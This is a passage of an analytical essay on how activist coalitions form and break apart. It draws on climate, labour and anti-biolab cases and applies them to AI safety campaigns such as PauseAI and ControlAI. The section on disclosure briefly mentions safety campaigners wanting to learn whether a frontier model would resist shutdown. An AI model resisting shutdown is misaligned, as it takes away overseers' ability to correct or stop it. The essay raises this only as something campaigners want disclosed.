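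Logan also said that "if we don't solve climate change, Black lives don't matter". Coretta Scott King had put survival first at the 1982 disarmament rally, but Logan did so to justify removing a demand for racial justice.

#### How large the split was

The reports describe a small breakaway group, and some of its founders had never belonged to XR US. VICE corrected its article to say that Logan's chapter was not affiliated with XR US. *XR US National Team's Statement on XR America* (Extinction Rebellion US, 2020) called the new body a "non-affiliated splinter group" and said XR's global support team did not recognise it. The episode shows that a movement can lose some committed activists when it widens its platform, but neither account gives the number who left.

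The dispute still did damage. XR US said XR America had used the XR US mailing list of more than 46,000 people without permission, after someone got access by deceiving the British organisation's technical team. This is one side's account of a bitter fight. Foytlin left the national team to work on a new XR project for vulnerable communities. A month before the email, she and Bea Ruiz, another member of the team, had gone on the radio programme Clearing the FOG (2020) to discuss XR UK's role. The programme said the British organisation was working to undermine the American emphasis on justice. A coalition that adds a contested demand might want to settle beforehand who controls its name and mailing list.

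VICE's polling figures weigh against Logan's strategy. In a 2019 Yale study, 11% of Republicans supported non-violent civil disobedience over climate change and 7% said they would consider taking part, while about 30% of Democrats might be open to it. In an April 2020 Yale poll, 69% of Hispanic and 57% of Black Americans were alarmed or concerned about rising temperatures, compared with 49% of white Americans. XR America was dropping a demand aimed at the more worried groups in order to attract people who mostly disliked its tactics.

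Even so, 7% of Republicans would be useful to a movement that needs only 3.5% of the population, if those people turned up. But a bill's sponsors, unlike a protest group, need legislators' votes. *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states* notes that moderate Democrats, especially in conservative states, may resist linking climate policy to justice because they fear losing conservative votes in the legislature. Surveys showing that social policies make climate packages more popular with the public do not remove that fear.

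Judging by the American case, extinction-risk campaigners may lose existing supporters when they form broader alliances. A pause campaign that adopts a demand about workplace discrimination may gain a civil-rights group but lose founders who consider the demand a distraction. The campaign would need to know how much each would contribute, which it could not learn by counting members.

### The BlueGreen Alliance and the Laborers' exit

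The Sierra Club and the United Steelworkers launched the BlueGreen Alliance in 2006. According to *Can push for climate bill forge a lasting labor-enviro alliance?* (Geman, 2009), the alliance had six unions and two environmental groups by August 2009. The alliance wanted a climate law that would create jobs. One of the unions was the Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA), which represents construction workers. Its president, Terry O'Sullivan, told a conference in February 2009 that companies had for too long held "a gun to our heads" by making workers choose between jobs and the earth.

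Three years later O'Sullivan led the union out of the alliance over Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline to carry oil from Canada to refineries on the Gulf Coast. On 18 January 2012 the Obama administration refused the pipeline a permit, a decision that LIUNA's *Statement on Keystone XL Pipeline Decision* (2012) called "politics at its worst". Two days later LIUNA (2012) announced that it had left. O'Sullivan said he was "repulsed" by unions that had lined up with "job killers like the Sierra Club". Construction unemployment was 16%, and his members had expected to build the pipeline.

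O'Sullivan did not reject the environmental message when he announced the exit. His statement praised the alliance's director and staff and called comprehensive climate legislation the best way to create jobs while protecting the planet. The alliance itself had taken no position on the pipeline, according to Laskow in *Labor Pains, Evergreen*. Independent opposition from some of its members was enough to prompt the exit.

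By then LIUNA also had less reason to stay. Congress had failed to pass the climate bill, and the federal stimulus money for green jobs had run out. The building trades unions had also formed a joint committee with the oil and gas industry, which could offer work. In terms of the invented negotiation earlier, the union had less to gain from the coalition and more to gain outside it. Neither change involved *f*, what a group loses by appearing beside a partner's message.

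Language did make the quarrel nastier. Opponents of the pipeline pointed out that it would create as few as 35 permanent jobs. Dave Mallino, LIUNA's legislative director, replied that his members go from one temporary job to the next and need enough hours to qualify for health insurance, so anyone who dismissed temporary work was dismissing them. More tactful opponents could have avoided the insult, but the union would still have lost the pipeline. Three years later the union was still lobbying for the project, and Mallino testified to the Senate (Mallino, 2015, *The Keystone XL Pipeline Approval Act*).

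#### The same unions on the same sides

Unions without construction jobs at stake opposed Keystone XL. Two transport unions did so in August 2011, and National Nurses United followed some months later. According to *The AFL-CIO and Keystone XL Pipeline* (2013), published by the labour historians' association LAWCHA, the Laborers, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers and the Teamsters pressed the AFL-CIO to endorse the pipeline outright. The federation settled for a resolution that favoured pipelines in general.

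In the current dispute over AI data centres, National Nurses United supports stopping construction and the electrical workers oppose it. Each union took the same position in the earlier fight over oil, although the campaigners used different arguments then. Their members' work predicts the unions' positions better than any campaign message does.

The alliance continued after the Laborers left. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Unions and Environmentalists Can Work Together* later listed the steelworkers, the car workers and the Service Employees International Union as members. But the alliance's neutrality on Keystone XL had not kept the Laborers from leaving. An AI coalition that takes no position on data centres could lose the electricians in the same way if its other members campaign for a moratorium under their own names.

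Joe Uehlein of the Labor Network for Sustainability told Laskow that environmentalists needed their own jobs programme, offering jobs that already existed, because a pipe fitter would be just as happy rebuilding the country's water systems. May Boeve, who led the climate group 350.org, admitted that many of her examples of joint work were "things that we want to stop". A campaign to pause frontier AI has the same difficulty, because a pause creates no work for electricians.

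### The right to know

Workers and environmentalists have also formed lasting alliances, and several of the best-studied ones were about toxic chemicals. In the early 1980s, safety activists in American factories struggled to learn the names and dangers of the products that workers handled, and environmentalists struggled to learn what those factories stored and released. *Blue-green coalitions* (2009) describes how the two groups joined forces in New Jersey to demand a right to know.

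The same disclosure could serve both workers and environmentalists. Edith Jeffrey, a historian who took part in New Jersey's campaign, explained that workers know best which practices inside a plant are hazardous, and that fixing these also protects the neighbours. Environmentalists, in return, bring in a larger public than the workforce. The New Jersey Work Environment Council grew out of this cooperation in 1986 and was still operating decades later.

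Mayer, Brown and Morello-Frosch (2010), in *Labor-Environmental Coalition Formation*, treat the right to know as a frame that joined the labour and environmental movements. Brian Mayer had already argued in a book that worry about hazardous materials could produce lasting alliances. *Blue–Green Coalitions* (2011), a review of that book, quotes a worker who said greens want to "save the whales and kill the workers". Chemical exposure gave such workers a reason to see environmentalists differently, because their own health was at risk.

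It is hard to say how much the frame achieved by itself, because the law's disclosure rules protected workers without requiring them to give up their jobs. A health frame would have done much less for the Laborers in 2012, since no description of Keystone XL's dangers would have replaced the wages. The frame seems to have worked by drawing attention to an interest the two sides already shared.

People who belonged to both the labour and environmental movements also helped. Tony Mazzocchi, an official of the oil and chemical workers' union, read Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and went on to organise scientists, environmentalists and unions behind workplace safety laws. In *School custodians and green cleaners*, Senier, Mayer and colleagues give such "bridge builders" part of the credit for a campaign to replace cleaning products in Boston's schools. *Cross-Movement coalition formation* (2009)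 found that they also helped members of a Massachusetts alliance develop a shared identity. These studies examined coalitions that had formed, so they cannot show how often a health frame or a bridge builder failed.

These alliances can also form around a possible disaster. In 2014 an underground fire was burning at a landfill near St. Louis, about 900 feet from a dump of nuclear waste. The Teamsters joined an environmental group and a workers' organisation to demand better safety measures. The worst outcome was still hypothetical, and federal and company statements were fairly reassuring, but the threat was to a place where people lived, and officials could carry out the demand. Health concerns have also drawn union members to climate protests. An organiser told The Nation's *Unions and Environmentalists* that union members at a march in Richmond, California, talked about a refinery fire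 and children with asthma.

Disclosure is the obvious AI equivalent. Unions want employers to tell workers when AI is monitoring them, and safety campaigners want companies to publish test results and report serious incidents. In New Jersey, workers and neighbours learned much the same thing from a list of chemicals. Safety campaigners would learn little about whether a frontier model would resist shutdown from a record of how an employer scores its staff. A single law could require both kinds of disclosure, but each partner would be supporting a clause for the other's sake, so the alliance would depend more on trust than New Jersey's did.

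### Framing, interest and voice

The climate cases differ most in what it would have taken to satisfy the people who complained.

| Dispute | What they wanted | What new wording could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 letter | Jobs, consultation and different priorities | Very little |
| Wretched of the Earth | Recognition of present harm, and a wider programme | Met the first request only |
| XR America | No justice demand | Little, since the dispute was over the platform |
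| Laborers and Keystone XL | Construction work | Removed an insult |

Giving a group a say in decisions resolves only some of these objections. The 1990 letter's signatories had no say in the Group of Ten's decisions and wanted one, but the Laborers left the BlueGreen Alliance even though they were members. When a union objects to an AI campaign, its officers may mention the word "extinction" along with who was invited and their members' jobs, as the 2019 signatories mentioned the future along with policing and reparations. Asking the officers which change would be enough for them to join is a better way to learn which objection matters most than counting how often they mention the word.

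## What studies of many coalitions find about joining and lasting

The Laborers left the BlueGreen Alliance over a pipeline, and Extinction Rebellion's American supporters split over a demand about justice. Single histories like these can't show how often each cause breaks up an alliance, so sociologists have looked for conditions that recur across many cases. Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, reviewed this research and identified five factors that influence whether organisations join forces:

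- Social ties. Past collaborations and the contacts of five key activists explained which groups joined Win Without War, a coalition against the Iraq War.
- Organisational structure. Groups that work on several issues join coalitions more readily than single-issue groups. So do groups with professional leaders and a clear division of labour, which can spare someone to attend meetings.
- Ideology, culture and identity. Groups with similar beliefs find it easier to cooperate.
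- Threats and opportunities. A hostile employer or a chance to change the law can bring groups together.
- Resources. In Los Angeles, Korean immigrants brought money to a joint campaign, and African Americans brought organising skills and contacts. But coalition work uses up time and money, so groups that are short of both tend to avoid it.

The review covers framing mostly under ideology and does not list it as a separate factor. An extinction-risk group could therefore have trouble finding partners for reasons unrelated to its message. For example, PauseAI works on one issue, so this research would predict that it joins fewer coalitions than a group like Public Citizen, which works on many.

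A coalition can also fail to form without anyone taking offence. When day-care workers went on strike in Berlin, feminist organisations never joined them. According to Ferree and Roth (1998), the feminists were busy with other issues and did not see the strike as theirs, and nobody in their organisations had the contacts to make the workers' case. A union that ignores a letter from ControlAI may do so for similar reasons.

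### When a change of message brought partners in

The review does include cases in which groups gained allies after changing their message. American suffragists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, did not work together at first because they disagreed about the proper roles of men and women. McCammon and Campbell (2002) found that the two began to cooperate once suffragists started arguing that women had special knowledge to bring to politics. This is good evidence that rhetoric can affect whether groups form alliances, although they also found that threats helped cause this one.

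The Ogoni people of the Niger Delta, whose main goals were indigenous rights and autonomy, made a larger compromise. To win the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International, they talked less about these goals and more about pollution and economic exploitation. They succeeded, partly because their leader, Ken Saro-Wiwa, was good with the media. Neighbouring peoples with similar grievances but less skilled leaders did not win this support.

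The Ogoni case suggests that the partner with less money is more likely to adapt its message. In AI politics, a small rights group that wants help from a well-funded safety organisation might start describing biased software as an early loss of human control. The alliance would then look like successful frame bridging even if the rights group had stopped saying what it cared about.

### How much partners need to agree

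In a meta-analysis of published research on coalition formation, McCammon and Van Dyke (2010) found that plentiful resources combined with compatible ideologies were often essential to a coalition, though compatible ideologies were sometimes enough by themselves. A shared threat could also activate existing ties between groups, but it did not produce a coalition when their ideologies were far apart.

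This gives little reason to hope that fear of AI companies will unite everybody. Researchers usually cite only one coalition between ideological opponents, the alliance of feminists and conservatives against pornography. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is therefore unusual in having both progressive and conservative signatories, but signing a declaration is a much looser form of cooperation than most of this research describes. Van Dyke and Amos also note that few researchers have studied right-wing coalitions, so the literature is a poor guide to how conservative groups choose partners.

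Haydu (2012) found something much closer to a wide tent in the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century. Three of the organisations involved opposed adulterated food for different reasons:

- The Farmers' Alliance in the West blamed big business in the East.
- The Woman's Christian Temperance Union thought that impure food caused diseased appetites, which led people to drink.
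- The National Consumers' League argued that women had to act because protecting the household was their job.

The groups took part in a range of political actions together despite their differences. Haydu concluded that these differences helped make a broader coalition possible and were not obstacles to overcome with a more inclusive frame. A farmer with no interest in temperance could still join for reasons of his own.

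Van Dyke and Amos reconcile Haydu's case with the rest of the literature by distinguishing loose coalitions from intensive ones. Groups can hold quite different beliefs if they cooperate only occasionally, but they need more closely aligned beliefs if they meet often and plan events together. In the Netherlands, for instance, members of a formal anti-war coalition argued so much over strategy and framing that they had trouble mobilising people.

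Their explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing separate studies of different movements. Nobody seems to have followed the same partners through a loose coalition and then an intensive one. Later reviews can make the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, a literature scan by the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) makes the same distinction but cites Van Dyke and Amos for it. The foundation's other scan, *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), adds that single-issue coalitions of convenience may be most useful when groups must mobilise quickly.

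If the distinction holds, extinction-risk framing should cause little trouble in a joint letter about state AI laws and much more in an organisation with a shared staff and spokesperson. Differences in belief may also lead groups to demand more of each other without preventing them from cooperating. The foundation's first scan cites Laroze and colleagues (2020), who found that coalition members offered better terms to people who shared their ideology. A union might therefore work with PauseAI but ask for more in return than it would ask of another union.

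### Counting the attempts that failed

Most studies start with an existing coalition and ask what its members had in common, which makes it hard to tell whether what they shared mattered. Suppose groups made 200 attempts to form a coalition, 40 succeeded, and partners shared a frame in 30 of those 40. A researcher who studied only the successes would find a shared frame in 75% of them. Both hypothetical sets of failures below are compatible with that result.

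| | Failures with a shared frame | Failures without one | Success rate with a shared frame | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 120 | 40 | 30 of 150 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| World B | 40 | 120 | 30 of 70 (43%) | 10 of 130 (8%) |

Sharing a frame makes no difference in World A, but in World B attempts with a shared frame succeed at more than five times the rate of those without one. The two worlds differ only in their failed attempts, which rarely leave archives or websites.

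Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, avoided part of this problem by including unsuccessful attempts. They studied the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle to explain why some organisations formed event coalitions there and others did not. They found that common interests and framing were necessary but not sufficient. Organisations' representatives also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, and to make credible promises to deliver what they had offered and settle the inevitable quarrels.

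This finding gives framing a larger role than Haydu's does, since even a coalition for a single protest needed some common framing. The two are compatible if "common" means that partners agreed on what to oppose but not why, as the clean-food campaigners did. The point about promises may be more useful for AI campaigns. A union asked to march beside PauseAI would want to know whether PauseAI will bring the stewards it promised. It would also want to know what PauseAI will do if its members bring placards about human extinction that the organisers had agreed to exclude, since an agreement on wording is of little use if one side can't make its supporters keep to it.

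Accounts of the Seattle coalition also depend heavily on who gives them. Dissent magazine's introduction to *Not Your Parents' Protest* (Epstein, 2000) praises the trade unionists, environmentalists and direct-action groups for a spirit of mutual support "rarely seen before—or replicated since". Yet many activists of colour felt alienated from the citywide organising. They complained that they constantly had to compromise and that organisers did too little to reach their communities. Both accounts can be accurate, because the large organisations could support each other and still neglect the small ones.

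### Cause affirmation in Roxbury

*Alliance Building across Social Movements* (Beamish and Luebbers, 2009) gives the most detailed account of how partners with different fears stayed together. Boston University's medical campus planned to build a high-security laboratory for research on the world's most dangerous pathogens. The site was in Roxbury, a poor and largely African American part of Boston that already had more than its share of junkyards, incinerators and bus depots. Residents who asked about the risks at a public forum in 2003 said that university officials belittled them. They saw the laboratory as another case of environmental racism.

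Peace and anti-weapons activists soon joined the residents. Most of the activists were white, well educated and from outside the city, and they saw the laboratory as part of a military build-up, a breach of weapons treaties or a waste of public health money. One peace activist recalled that people from the suburbs would come to early meetings and say the laboratory had to be stopped because it would develop biological weapons, and that the residents "didn't like that".

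Beamish and Luebbers interviewed 94 people on both sides of the dispute, including 62 who were active in the coalition. They attribute the survival of the coalition, which listed 58 member groups, to four processes.

They call the earliest one cause affirmation. The outside groups accepted that the residents' complaint about justice was the coalition's main cause and that the residents would lead. The peace groups kept their own reasons but put them second, which the residents considered non-negotiable. Important plans needed a vote at a coalition meeting and then the approval of the residents' leader and her inner circle.

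An extinction-risk group that did the same for a union would have to campaign mainly against, say, automated dismissal, and let union officers veto its plans. Many safety campaigners would reasonably refuse, since they think extinction is the larger danger. The Roxbury activists had an easier choice because everyone wanted to stop the same building, so they could put their own reasons second without changing their demand.

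The coalition also divided up the work, which Beamish and Luebbers call strategic deployment. The outside activists had drafted a state bill to regulate the laboratory, but residents objected that regulating it meant admitting that someone could build it. After long discussion, the coalition voted to pursue the bill as a secondary tactic and present it as a way to stop the laboratory. From then on, the residents canvassed their neighbourhoods and packed public meetings, while the outsiders collected experts' signatures, wrote opinion pieces and lobbied nearby towns. This left the two groups with fewer joint decisions to quarrel over.

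In Roxbury, the group with the larger, more speculative fear was willing to settle for regulation, but the group with the local, present-day grievance rejected it. This may surprise people who expect extinction-risk campaigners to be the uncompromising side.

The third process was exclusion. The residents' group expelled its own co-chair, who was often on television, because members thought he was acting in his own interest. The leader of an outside peace group had to leave after she appeared to raise money for her own organisation at a coalition event. One outside activist called her expulsion a disaster, but it reassured residents, whose main fear had been that wealthier allies would take over.

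Finally, members took on each other's reasons. A public health activist from outside Roxbury said that racism had become his "real reason for fighting them". One resident remembered telling reporters that she objected only to the location, but she later came to believe that such a laboratory had no real purpose "except for weapons of mass destruction". This was a version of an argument that had annoyed her neighbours at the early meetings, and she accepted it after working for several years with the people who made it.

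This case does not show that the same approach would work elsewhere. Beamish and Luebbers chose the coalition because it had lasted, and the interviews they quote date from 2006 and 2007, at least three years after the residents' first protests. By then the people who could not accept the residents' terms had left or been thrown out, which explains some of the harmony. The laboratory was also an imminent threat at a known location, and many of the outside activists lived within three miles of it. The coalition had not prevented construction, although by 2009 lawsuits had delayed the laboratory's opening at the highest security level.

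### Leaders, members and the coalition's frame

In Roxbury, the activists who negotiated mostly spoke for small groups, whereas a large union has to satisfy many more people. Croteau and Hicks (2003) studied how the frames of individuals, organisations and a coalition fit together, and a mismatch can occur between any two of these levels.

An imaginary call-centre worker blames her manager for using software to time her breaks. Her union blames employers who refuse to bargain over technology, and it has joined a coalition which says that AI companies are building systems nobody can control. The union's frame fits the coalition's fairly well, because both are about who makes decisions. The worker's frame fits her union's, but she may see no connection between her breaks and an uncontrollable AI. If her union never explains one, its officers will have an agreement with the coalition that their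 members don't recognise.

Kleidman and Rochon (1997) describe how organisations in national coalitions have to answer both to their partners and to their own local members, and the two groups may want different things. This is one reason a union might leave a coalition that its president likes.

Van Dyke and Amos, citing Croteau and Hicks, write that partners often develop frames through their dealings with each other. A shared frame in an old coalition may therefore be a result of cooperation rather than its cause, as it partly was in Roxbury. Researchers who ask members about their beliefs years later will find it hard to tell whether the frame or the cooperation came first, or to separate the frame's effect from that of the trust that developed alongside it.

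### Why coalitions weaken after a threat passes

According to Van Dyke and Amos, the factors that help a coalition form also help it last, as do the commitment and trust that develop as partners work together. In one alliance of labour and community groups, for instance, the community groups left it to the unions to represent workers, which helped prevent conflict. An interfaith coalition held sessions in which grassroots supporters questioned the people who had acted on its behalf.

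Threats are a less stable basis for a coalition. Staggenborg (1986) studied American abortion-rights organisations and found that they worked together when they faced a threat, such as cuts to public funding for abortions, or saw an opportunity. Her explanation is that supporters donate more when a victory or a defeat looks close, so organisations can afford joint work and compete less for donors.

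The same reasoning suggests that after the emergency, donations fall and the organisations compete again. Staggenborg found that groups were least likely to overcome ideological differences, even small ones, when competition for resources was high and success seemed remote. A phrase that a partner ignored during the emergency can then become a reason to leave, even though the partner's opinion of it has not changed.

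If this applies to AI, the coalition against federal pre-emption of state laws is at risk whenever Congress loses interest in pre-emption. Extinction-risk campaigners may feel they face a permanent emergency, but their partners joined to defend particular laws. Differences over framing should also matter more in a campaign for an international pause, which looks a long way off, than in one for an audit bill that is a few votes short.

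Heaney and Rojas (2011) documented a coalition collapse of this kind in the American anti-war movement. After Democrats won the White House, many Democratic activists stopped taking part because they had seen Republican leadership as the problem.

Events can also make an old disagreement more important. Feminists for Life, which opposed abortion, had worked with the National Organization for Women on the Equal Rights Amendment and on campaigns against domestic and sexual violence. Feminist organisations did not often discuss abortion in the early 1970s, but the issue became central to them after the Supreme Court's decision in Roe v. Wade, and Feminists for Life had increasing difficulty finding partners. The AI groups that signed a declaration with one line about superintelligence could face a similar test if Congress voted on a superintelligence ban.

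Coalitions sometimes also end because they run out of money. The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network lasted ten years, with unions supplying staff and means of communication. In that time, its members came to support causes on which they had previously taken no position. Obach (1999) attributes its collapse to a combination of declining resources, ideological differences and communication failures. He might have blamed ideology alone if he had interviewed only the environmentalists who were angriest about the unions' beliefs.

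### When diverse coalitions win

A lasting coalition is of limited use if it never changes a law. Early studies of lobbying found that groups working in coalition did no better than other groups, or did worse. More recent research suggests that the benefit depends on the issue and the partners.

Junk (2019) argues in *When Diversity Works* that a coalition of different interests signals broad support to policymakers, but that its members may find it harder to cooperate and have less incentive to contribute. Junk tested this on 50 issues in five European countries. Diverse coalitions were more likely to succeed than coalitions of similar groups on issues that attracted a lot of attention, but less likely to on issues that attracted little.

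For an obscure technical standard on model testing, safety groups might do best to lobby with other safety groups. For a prominent bill on frontier AI, support from unions and churches should help more, so concessions on framing to win it should be easier to justify. Junk's results suggest that the union in the invented negotiation would improve the bill's chances more if the bill were in the news, and perhaps not at all if nobody had heard of it. But organisations may choose to build broad coalitions when a salient bill already looks winnable, which would make those coalitions seem more effective than they are.

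The kind of diversity in a coalition also matters. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed by American federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions with varied types of organisation, but not those of bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Civil servants may care less than members of Congress about support from both parties, so a left-right alliance on AI could still be valuable in the Senate. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that partisan diversity can also encourage members to contribute more, if they take it as a sign that the coalition will win.

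A coalition's message may be harder to change than its membership. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) and Mahoney (2008), in two large studies of lobbying, stress that a single group has difficulty reframing an issue once a collective frame is established. If newspapers already treat AI safety as a debate about extinction, a union's members might still associate ControlAI's campaign with extinction even if ControlAI dropped the word from its leaflets.

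Simply having a coalition partner can also change how people see an organisation. *Coalitions as frames*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, reports online survey experiments about an environmental organisation. Some participants read that it had formed a coalition with an organisation campaigning on a different polarised issue. The rest of the text was the same for everyone, and this mention alone changed participants' support. Part of the effect was a loss of support among people who became less willing to see the organisation as a real environmental group, and this was significantly stronger among Republicans.

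Unlike most coalition research, these experiments separate the effect of one element of a campaign's presentation from the effects of trust and money. But they measure the reactions of bystanders, not members or officers. If a teachers' union were named beside ControlAI, some parents might see it less as a teachers' union, even if the joint leaflet were entirely about chatbots in schools. This effect might be smaller than in the experiments if parents do not yet associate AI safety with one party.
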